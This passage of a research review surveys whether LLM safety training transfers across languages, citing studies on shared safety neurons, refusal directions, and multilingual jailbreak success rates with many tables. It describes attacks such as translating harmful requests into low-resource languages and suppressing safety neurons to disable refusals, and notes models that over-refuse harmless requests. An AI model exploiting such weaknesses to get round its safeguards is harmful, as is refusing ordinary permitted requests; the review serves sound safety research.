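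In Qwen, suppressing the shared neurons had a little over a third of the effect of suppressing all the safety neurons, and in Llama about a sixth, so much of the refusal behaviour depended on neurons outside the shared set. Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but their figures don't support this. Suppressing the shared pathways had most of the full effect in Llama. In Qwen, it did more damage than suppressing all the pathways, although the shared ones are only a small part of the total. The units evidently interact, so it is hard to tell from this kind of test how much each group contributes.

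*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for shared neurons in models that accept images as well as text. The study looked for neurons that respond to harmful content in both forms, and in both English and at least one other language. Suppressing these neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B raised the ASR for requests with harmful text from 19.6% to 51.0% across ten languages, while suppressing neurons specific to a single language raised it only to 26.4%. Suppressing the shared neurons changed scores on two tests of general ability by less than a point, so the damage was largely limited to refusals.

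These experiments show that refusals depend on the shared units, but not that strengthening those units is enough to produce refusals, which may also depend on other parts of the model.

### Training only the safety units

Both 2026 studies of text models also trained the units they had found. They updated only the English safety units, which include all the safety units that other languages share with English and make up between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model's parameters. The training data paired harmful English requests with refusals and included translations of both into the other languages. The main results therefore show the effect of training one set of parameters on many languages, not the effect of English data alone.

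Training the pathways in Llama-3.1-8B changed the ASR as follows.

| Language | AdvBench-x before | AdvBench-x after | MultiJail before | MultiJail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 12.5% | 0.4% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 19.2% | 0.6% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 40.1% | 2.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 48.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 5.7% |

The largest improvements are also the least certain. According to *Who Bridges Safety?*, the model that judged the answers agreed with a second judge on 97% of answers in English but only 67% in Bengali and 65% in Swahili. The trained models did better than the originals under both judges, so the evidence that they improved is stronger than the evidence for how much.

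To test how much the choice of neurons matters, the researchers trained an equal number of random neurons on the same data. In Llama, training random neurons lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 5.2%, while training the selected neurons lowered it to 0.2%, so most of the gain came from the multilingual data rather than the choice of neurons. The choice mattered much more in Qwen3-8B, where random neurons lowered the rate on MultiJail only from 19.9% to 19.5% and the selected ones lowered it to 8.8%.

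Training so few parameters also preserved the models' general abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma-2-9B's parameters, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 79.0 to 12.9, whereas training only the safety neurons left it at 79.4. After pathway training, false refusals on the safe prompts in XSTest fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen.

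Both studies also left one language out of the training data and tested the model in that language. Training without Bengali examples lowered Llama's ASR in Bengali from around 70% to 12.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail, while including them lowered it to 0.6% and 6.0%. In the pathway study, Gemma's average ASR on MultiJail over five left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. This is strong evidence that safety transfers to languages missing from the training data, although that data covered several other languages at once.

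### Whether English examples are enough

Both studies also repeated the training with English examples only. The table gives the average ASR over several languages.

| Units and model | AdvBench-x: untrained | English only | All languages | MultiJail: untrained | English only | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
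| Neurons, Gemma-2-9B | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Pathways, Gemma-2-9B | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

When Zhang and colleagues trained the neurons on English data alone, Llama became much safer, Qwen improved little, and Gemma became far less safe. They explain Gemma's result by saying that what the model learned stayed confined to English. That could account for a lack of improvement in other languages, but not for a rate of unsafe responses more than five times as high as before. The pathway study also used Gemma-2-9B and found a clear improvement. The two studies trained different parts of the network with different settings, so the harm may have come from how the neurons were trained rather than from the English data.

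The last row of the table lists Qwen's untrained rate on MultiJail as 15.2%, but another comparison in *Who Bridges Safety?*, with two more languages, lists it as 28.1%. It is therefore unclear whether English-only training made Qwen less safe on MultiJail or slightly safer. Either way, the rate after English-only training was nearly three times as high as after training with data in all languages.

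A formula in the pathway study shows why a language's own examples can matter even when the mechanism is shared. If language s is English and the training data also include language t with weight α, the change in the loss for language t after one small step is roughly

ΔLₜ ≈ −η(gₛ · gₜ + α gₜ · gₜ)

where the products cover only the parameters of the shared pathway. The second product is never negative, because it multiplies a gradient by itself. In the earlier example of interference, with gₛ = (3, 1) and gₜ = (−1, 2), the first product is −1 and gₜ · gₜ is 5. Adding examples in language t with any weight above 0.2 then turns the rise in its loss into a fall. Two languages can thus share a pathway and still need data in both. The formula assumes that a language's safety gradient is close to zero outside its own pathway.

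On the shared pathways, the safety signals of every other tested language pointed in broadly the same direction as those of English, which favours transfer. The agreement was generally weaker for languages with less pretraining text, and *Who Bridges Safety?* suggests that Nepali may depend more on its own examples. But when Nepali was left out of Gemma's training, its ASR on MultiJail still fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, while Bengali's fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%. Examples in other languages may have made up for Nepali's weaker link to English.

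Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that training on English examples alone can be enough to improve safety in other languages. They used data in six languages to find the shared neurons, then trained those neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, only on English. Across ten languages, the attack success rate for requests with harmful text fell from 29.3% to 5.6% in Gemma-3-4B, from 16.2% to 2.9% in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 19.6% to 6.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the four languages not used to find the neurons (Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian), the rates fell about as much, to 5.5%, 3.0% and 8.5% for the three models respectively.

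English training also helped when Shi and colleagues did not target the shared neurons. Training all the parameters lowered the three ten-language rates to 6.9%, 7.1% and 9.3%, and training random neurons lowered them to 14.5%, 9.0% and 12.4%. English-only training has thus reduced harmful answers across languages in several more models since Li and colleagues' work on toxic text, and it can work without researchers first locating a shared mechanism.

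However, most of the languages in these tests have plenty of text. On a separate set of requests in Javanese, training the shared neurons of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the ASR only from 5.7% to 4.8%, and training all the parameters on English raised it to 8.6%. One model, Gemma, also refused more harmless requests after training, 20 out of 218 compared with 4 before.

### When a harmful request does not trigger a refusal

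A shared refusal mechanism works only if the request activates it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this with three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A model could fail to refuse because it doesn't detect that the request is harmful, or because it does and answers anyway.

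To tell these apart, the researchers gave each request a harmfulness score. They averaged the model's internal activity over harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as the harmfulness direction. A request's score is how far its activity lies in that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

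But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 3. In Khmer, they score around 4 and −1. The model separates the two kinds equally well in both languages, but it answers the harmful requests in Khmer because they score below 5. Aziz and colleagues found this pattern. When they increased the harmfulness signal, the models refused many more requests in low-resource languages, and those languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones.

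They then built a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. It strengthens the signal for requests it classifies as harmful and removes it for the others, without changing the model's parameters. With data from high-resource languages only, refusals of harmful requests in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 54.5%. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language added, they rose to 67.2%, while false refusals went from 9.8% to 12.7%. Llama needed these added examples, because with high-resource data alone the classifier made it worse at refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

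The models still answered about a third of the harmful requests. The classifier had mislabeled as harmless nearly all of those that Gemma answered. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled two thirds of them as harmful, and the model answered despite the stronger signal, so a weak signal explains only part of Qwen's failures.

The overlap with English seems to shrink as a language's resources decline. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared how three models represent harmfulness in English and in 17 other languages. They measured the angle between the representations, where 0° means they point the same way and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle was 40–65° for high-resource languages and about 85–90° for those with the least text. The cosine of the angle gives the largest share of a harmfulness signal that can carry over to English, which is 77% at 40°,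 42% at 65° and less than 9% at 85°. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact in low-resource languages but receives too little input. That also fits the faint refusal signals that other researchers measured in several African languages.

The angles may exaggerate the difference. The researchers found each representation by training a separate classifier for every language, and two classifiers can use different features to make the same distinction. This could explain why the angles are large even for high-resource languages, where refusals transfer well. The scores from Aziz and colleagues suggest that more of the harmfulness signal carries over between languages than the angles suggest. But a signal can be strong enough to rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still be too weak to trigger a refusal.

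If the overlap shrinks in this way, the effect of English safety data should depend on the target language. It should work well in Spanish or German, where harmful requests already activate the mechanism that English training strengthens. In a language like Khmer, which the model understands but where the signal is weak, a few dozen local examples might achieve more than thousands more in English. In the languages with the least text, where the model may barely represent harmfulness, more refusal examples in any language may do little until the model has learned more of the language.

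Making the model quicker to refuse in every language would be a poor substitute. In the invented example, lowering the refusal threshold from 5 to 3.5 would catch most of the harmful requests in Khmer, but harmless English requests, which score around 3, would then be close to the threshold.

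## The view that each language needs its own safety data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests in several languages, reports that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages. Some languages benefited from transfer, while others needed more data of their own. The model had already seen other languages in pretraining, where about 8% of the text, or some 1.2 trillion tokens, was multilingual.

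Supporters of this view point to languages in which models rarely refuse harmful requests and to harms that English data doesn't cover. Either would be a reason to collect safety examples in each language, which costs far more than collecting them only in English.

### The refusal signal in four African languages

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. The researchers took English requests that a model should refuse and translated them into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote them with local idioms and settings while keeping their harmful purpose. The resulting data set, LoDNA, pairs literal translations with culturally adapted versions, which helps separate the effect of language from that of culture.

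Instead of relying on a judge to grade the answers, the researchers measured the activity inside each model at the end of the request. Write r_en for the average activity on harmful English requests minus the average on harmless ones, and r_t for the same difference in language t. The share of the English signal that language t retains is

retained share = (r_t · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

At 100%, harmful and harmless requests in language t are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0%, the direction does not separate them on average. A negative value means the harmful requests lie slightly on the harmless side. For literal Swahili requests in Llama, the two products are 4.73 and 17.32, so the share is 27.3%. The table shows the share for literal requests first, then for adapted ones.

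| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Swahili in Llama is the only combination of language and model above 10%, and half of the figures for literal translations are negative. Cultural adaptation changed the share by about 3 percentage points at most, so nearly all of the signal was already missing from the literal translations. This doesn't prove that culture is unimportant, because the literal translations had too little signal for adaptation to reduce it much further.

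The researchers also estimated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or a local equivalent. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. Hausa accounted for most of this, with 3.6% for literal requests, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. However, Hausa retained less of the English signal than Twi in every model in the table, so the signal is at best a rough guide to where a model will refuse. The estimate misses refusals in unusual wording or in the wrong language.

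Many answers were too garbled to count as a refusal or as useful help. Qwen2.5 often switched to French, Wolof or Yoruba when the request was in Twi. The models split Amharic text into many small fragments and produced corrupted script, and this splitting may also have distorted the internal measurements. But incomprehension cannot explain every failure, because Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

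All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers observed the signal but did not change it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) did test interventions, in languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. A refusal direction from a language in which the model was already fairly safe changed its refusals in many other languages, but one from a language in which it rarely refused did not work reliably in any. A mechanism that developed in English may therefore be usable in other languages even when requests in those languages barely activate it.

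English may also be a poor reference point. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues derived from ten high-resource languages worked well in most of the languages they tested. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that, in a model's late layers, English shares fewer safety features with other languages than those languages share with one another. The LoDNA figures come from a middle layer, where languages generally share more, so the late-layer finding can explain only part of the difference.

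### Harms that English data leaves out

Even perfect translation would leave gaps. Safety data translated from English will not contain a euphemism that exists only in Hausa. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a refusal policy written for one country may be wrong in the other. A refusal that refers someone in Ghana to an American helpline counts as safe by the usual measure but is not much use to them.

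Much multilingual safety data still starts out in English. Some filters, which are separate models that check requests and answers for harm, now cover as many as 119 languages, but their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of safety test questions and found that they often miss variation within a language and harms specific to a culture. Chinese tests, for example, include risk categories that English tests lack, such as political sensitivity, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026).

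Some projects start with local knowledge instead. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), 155 experts, including lawyers, physicians, bankers and religious leaders, wrote queries about sensitive subjects in their fields. The researchers derived safety policies and tests in ten African languages from these queries. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that filters designed mainly for English became much less accurate when the prompts were fully localised.

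*IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with culturally grounded prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7% were unsafe and 12.4% ambiguous. The models differed greatly, with 49.5% of Qwen's answers unsafe and 84% of Grok-3's safe. But a high unsafe rate on local prompts could come from the language as easily as from the culture. Separating the two effects takes matched pairs like those in LoDNA, where the language mattered far more than the culture.

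### How often models fail outside English

In 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. Models have improved since then, but the gap remains. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests a model handled safely in English, the average share that got harmful answers in the low-resource languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

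Migone is a vice president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in this result. In what appears to be the same study, Welo Data (2026) reported that the rate of unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. The increases were largest in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*.

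Models can also be less safe in languages with plenty of online text than in English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 80.6% in Bengali, but only 69.5% in Turkish, which has more text online than Bengali. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models that accept speech. They gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, and one open model, Voxtral, did so for 28% in Spanish and French.

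The size of the gap varies greatly between models. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B refused 97.9% of harmful requests in English and 86.2% in Swahili. The refusal rate fell from 92.7% to 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.5% to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Large gaps are not inevitable, since two newer open models in Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test almost never gave harmful answers to translated requests.

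A gap between languages in a finished model is also weak evidence of how much safety has transferred from English. Suppose safety tuning only on English examples lowers a model's ASR from 80% to 5% in English and from 80% to 40% in Hausa. The tuned model is eight times as likely to give a harmful answer in Hausa as in English, but the English examples have halved its rate of harmful answers in Hausa. To measure transfer, researchers need to test the model before and after training and know which languages the training data contained.

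### How the choice of measure changes the result

Counting only the requests that a model handled safely in English can make the model look less safe in other languages when it isn't. A model may answer the same request safely on one attempt and harmfully on the next. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 20% chance of a harmful answer in every language. On average, the model answers 80 of them safely in English, then answers 16 of those 80 harmfully in Hausa. That 20% failure rate looks like a gap between the languages, even though the model is equally safe in both. This method also leaves out requests that the model answers harmfully in English but safely in Hausa, so it cannot show that a model is safer outside English.

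Migone calculated the rates in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the calculation, although their answers stayed the same. The ranking of language families is also uncertain, because families with high failure rates may have had more faulty translations. The models still differed in how they handled the families in all of Migone's checks, so translation errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

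Three tests of Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba show how much results depend on the definition of failure. Wang and colleagues found that the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), it never refused. But in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the model gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 8 of 75 requests (at most 11%) in each of five languages, including Yoruba, and to none in English.

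The tests used different requests and judges, which could account for some of the difference. The results could also all be right if most of the Yoruba answers were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. Such answers might count as failures in a test of whether the model complied but would count as safe in a test for harmful content. No Yoruba speaker checked the machine's labels in the third test, so its low rate is also uncertain.

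*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that low rates of harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. Automated judges could not replace native speakers in distinguishing poor comprehension from safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with good comprehension and a low attack success rate in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

*TukaBench* (2026) deals with the problem by counting "deflections", answers that are incoherent or off the subject, separately from refusals and harmful answers. Models deflected much more often in Igbo than in Chichewa, although both are in the study's lowest group for available text. The expected pattern of more failures in languages with less text became clear only when the researchers added deflections to harmful answers. The models also refused many harmless requests, often close to half.

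### Separating the possible causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical method from educational testing to separate these possible causes. Examiners use it to estimate how able a student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the "students" are language models, the "questions" are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

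P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%.

- θ is the model's robustness, its general tendency to answer harmful requests safely.
- δ adjusts that robustness for one language. It is negative if the model is weaker in that language than its English results would suggest.
- β is the hardness of the request in English. A hard request is one that models often fail to refuse.
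- γ is the difficulty of the language, which applies to all models and requests.
- τ is the prompt-specific gap, the additional difficulty of one request in one language.
- α measures how sharply the request distinguishes robust models from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For a model with θ = 1 and a request with β = 0 and α = 2, the probability of a safe English answer is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the number in the square brackets falls from 1 to 0.5 and the probability falls to 73%. If this request also has a gap τ of 0.7, the probability falls to 40%. An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) would show only the overall drop, not whether the model, the language or the particular request caused it.

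The answers alone can't determine all these numbers, because raising γ for Swahili by 0.1 and lowering τ by 0.1 for every Swahili request would leave each prediction unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests on which the models behaved most alike across languages and kept τ close to zero for them. They also assumed that most of the other gaps were small. When they simulated data in which half of the requests had a real gap, in a mix resembling their own results, about 27% of the requests chosen this way had one, compared with 50% for a random choice. The method helps, but the division between γ and τ is still approximate.

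They applied it to 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, varying the randomness of the answers to make 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and on a sample it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time.

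Answers in low-resource languages varied more from one attempt to the next, so single-attempt tests are less reliable there. Prompt-specific gaps were also more common in those languages. Outside the 40 reference requests, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were larger for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Including τ improved predictions on a randomly held-out fifth of the data, where the full model ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a version without τ.

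Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable or serious problems in 11% of them. Such errors can make a model look safer if the harmful meaning disappears, or less safe if the judge grades its answer against the original English request.

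The native speakers also examined 30 translations that were accurate but had extreme gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the local culture. This supports the argument that translated English prompts are a poor test of safety in other languages, but the sample is small and was chosen for its unusual cases.

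The English originals also had problems. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to protect a credit card from criminals. A model that refuses this request is scored as safe, even though it should answer.

### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, though it should be the safest for almost every model if safety depended mainly on having data in each language. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

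The reversal was large in Grok, whose average ASR was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension does not explain it, because only 2.2% of the Grok answers in an audit suggested that the model had failed to understand the request. The DeepSeek result is much weaker evidence. Its ASR was only about 3%, and replacing GPT-5.2 with another judge changed it by up to 0.8 percentage points, so small differences between languages may not be real.

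Counting 61 configurations overstates the breadth of the evidence, because several are the same model with different settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models, nearly the same proportion as among all 61 configurations. The finding also held for 19 to 22 configurations when the researchers used each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English.

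One possible explanation is that the requests, which were written in English, lost some force in translation. But a second data set, with machine translations and different requests, gave a similar result for 22 of 53 configurations. The affected models changed somewhat, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. The cause remains unknown, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced safety and helpfulness differently when training the models.

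Commercial services can also filter a model's inputs or outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, leaves open whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. If a filter is responsible, more safety tuning of the model in Swahili, for example, may not fix the problem.

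### Whether a language's own examples would close the gap

If a model fails in Hausa, its existing training was insufficient, but adding Hausa safety examples might not be enough to fix it. The LoDNA and 79-language studies tested finished models and did not train any. Meta's finding about Llama 3 is more direct evidence because it concerns how safety data affected several languages during development.

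Some evidence suggests that local safety data has limits. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that models remained weak in low-resource languages whether their safety training used one language or several. In those languages, the models gave more harmful answers, and they followed instructions poorly, which made their answers less relevant. Refusal examples directly address only the harmful answers.

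Aya 101 illustrates the second problem. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that the model understood Yoruba poorly, despite being trained on it among other languages, and refused none of the Yoruba prompts. It also had a high ASR in English, so it had little safety to transfer. However, its Yoruba data was part of its general training, and training on Yoruba refusals could produce a different result.

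## Results when each language is trained alone and tested in the others

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each of 12 European languages and tested every copy in all 12, using a data set they built called RefusEU. Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in all 11 other languages, though they conclude that safety does not reliably transfer from English.

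### How the experiment worked

The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which are also the six European languages that Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.1. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

Language models wrote questions in each language about 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, invasion of privacy and election fraud. The questions cover the same subjects in every language but are not translations, so some languages may have harder questions. Each training question came with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. There were 2,889 such pairs per language for DPO, and 1,400 separate test questions, 100 for each kind of harm. Five kinds of harm made up 61% of the training pairs, while suicide and self-harm had only 35 pairs per language.

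The researchers started from versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) whose refusals other developers had already removed. Before training, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 59.4% of the test questions and the 70B model to 67.9%. The researchers trained the 8B model on each language separately, and both models on several mixes of languages.

### One language at a time

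The table shows the 8B model's attack success rate (ASR) in each language. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results. For example, the ASR in Latvian averaged 17.6% when the model was trained on one of the other 11 languages alone. When it was trained on Latvian alone, the ASR in the other 11 averaged 22.0%.

| Language | Before training | Trained on this language | Trained on English | Trained on another language, average | Other languages after training on this one, average |
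|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.71% | 0.94% | 0.94% | 12.8% | 2.7% |
| German | 26.18% | 1.21% | 1.67% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Italian | 64.32% | 4.71% | 2.86% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| French | 49.71% | 1.14% | 4.29% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Spanish | 73.46% | 0.79% | 0.43% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Portuguese | 70.21% | 4.86% | 0.36% | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Polish | 78.96% | 3.43% | 2.04% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Czech | 58.79% | 1.24% | 2.41% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
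| Slovak | 62.14% | 5.00% | 3.63% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Slovenian | 58.21% | 1.57% | 2.09% | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Lithuanian | 41.93% | 4.96% | 3.41% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 53.89% | 8.07% | 6.16% | 17.6% | 22.0% |

The rate fell in all 132 combinations of a training language and a different test language. On average, it fell from 59.4% to 10.3% in languages without training examples, compared with 3.2% in the training language. The smallest relative drop was about a third, from 26.18% to 17.06%, in German after training in Slovenian.

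English was the best language to train on. English examples reduced the ASR more than a language's own examples did in 7 of 11 languages (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian). Some of these differences are small, and a rate of 5% measured on 1,400 questions has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. But the difference in Portuguese, 0.36% after English training and 4.86% after Portuguese training, is too large to come from the choice of questions.

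Latvian was at the other extreme. English training brought the Latvian rate down to 6.16%, while Latvian training brought the English rate down only to 35%. A possible reason is that Latvian examples change fewer of the parameters that other languages use. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that the neurons involved in safety overlap more among high-resource languages than between low-resource languages and any others. The result also resembles the asymmetry between refusal directions in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*

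The amount of text in a language cannot fully explain how well it works as a training language. French was nearly as good as English, but Italian and Portuguese were no better than Slovak and Slovenian, which have less text.

The quality of the training pairs also varied by language. A researcher read machine translations of 100 pairs per language and judged every preferred answer to be a safe refusal. The rejected answer was clearly dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones, so the model may have learned less from the Latvian pairs. This doesn't explain all the differences between languages, though, because French also had only 63 and was a much stronger training language than Polish, which had 96.

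### Related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between closely related languages. Spanish training lowered the Portuguese rate to 1.93%, and Portuguese training lowered the Spanish rate to 2.07%. Polish training brought the Czech rate to 5.60%, and Czech training brought the Polish rate to 3.88%. But English, French and German training each produced a lower Czech rate than Polish training did, and a lower Polish rate than Czech training did.

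A fairer comparison allows for the fact that some languages are better to train on and some are easier to improve. If relatedness made no difference, a rough estimate of the rate in language t after training on language s would be

expected rate = aₛ + bₜ − m

where aₛ is the average rate in other languages after training on s, bₜ is the average rate in t after training on other languages, and m is the overall average of 10.3%. For Spanish training and Portuguese questions, this is 8.9 + 7.0 − 10.3, or 5.6%.

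| Training language | Test language | Expected ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Portuguese | 5.6% | 1.93% |
| Portuguese | Spanish | 10.2% | 2.07% |
| Polish | Czech | 6.1% | 5.60% |
| Czech | Polish | 8.6% | 3.88% |
| Slovak | Czech | 9.3% | 4.61% |
| Czech | Slovak | 9.7% | 6.10% |
| Lithuanian | Latvian | 23.3% | 13.79% |
| Latvian | Lithuanian | 25.7% | 18.04% |

The measured rate is lower in all eight cases, though only slightly for Polish to Czech. This supports the claim that safety training in one language improves safety in closely related ones. The advantage does not extend to whole language families. After training in French, the rate in Italian was 13.36%, the worst result for French training in any language and far above the expected 3.8%.

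### Answers in the wrong language

Some of the apparent transfer in the 8B model came with a change in the language of its answers. The starting model answered 73.8% of Slovak questions in Slovak, but after English training it did so for 23.4%. At most about a quarter of the Slovak questions therefore got a safe answer in Slovak. Most of the other answers were probably in English.

French training had an even stronger effect, lowering the ASR in Slovenian to 1.38%, slightly below the 1.57% after training on Slovenian. But only 3.4% of the answers were in Slovenian. A model that switches to English before refusing may be using what it learned about English requests without having become any better at refusing in Slovenian.

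For Slovak questions, the attack success rate (ASR) was highest after training in the languages that led to the most answers in Slovak. After Italian training, 78.6% of the answers were in Slovak and the ASR was 25.32%. After French training, 7.6% were in Slovak and the ASR was 1.87%. There were exceptions, such as Lithuanian training, after which the ASR was 12.32% even though only 5.1% of the answers were in Slovak.

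Answering in a different language from the question cannot explain all of the transfer. After English training, the 8B model answered Spanish questions in Spanish 99.9% of the time, yet its attack success rate (ASR) in Spanish fell from 73.46% to 0.43%. The 70B model, also after English training, answered in the language of the question at least 99% of the time in every language, and its average ASR fell from 67.93% to 5.12%.

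Training on a language's own refusals did not reliably keep the model answering in that language either. After German training, the 8B model answered only 17.0% of German questions in German, down from 88.1%. DPO may be partly responsible. Both answers in each training pair were in German, and DPO can lower the probability of both while widening the gap between them. English refusals can then become more likely, even though they appear in neither answer.

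### Mixes of languages

The next table compares four mixes with the starting models. Each figure is the average ASR over the languages in the group.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 8B: all | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource | 70B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 59.38% | 67.17% | 68.69% | 67.93% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
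| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |

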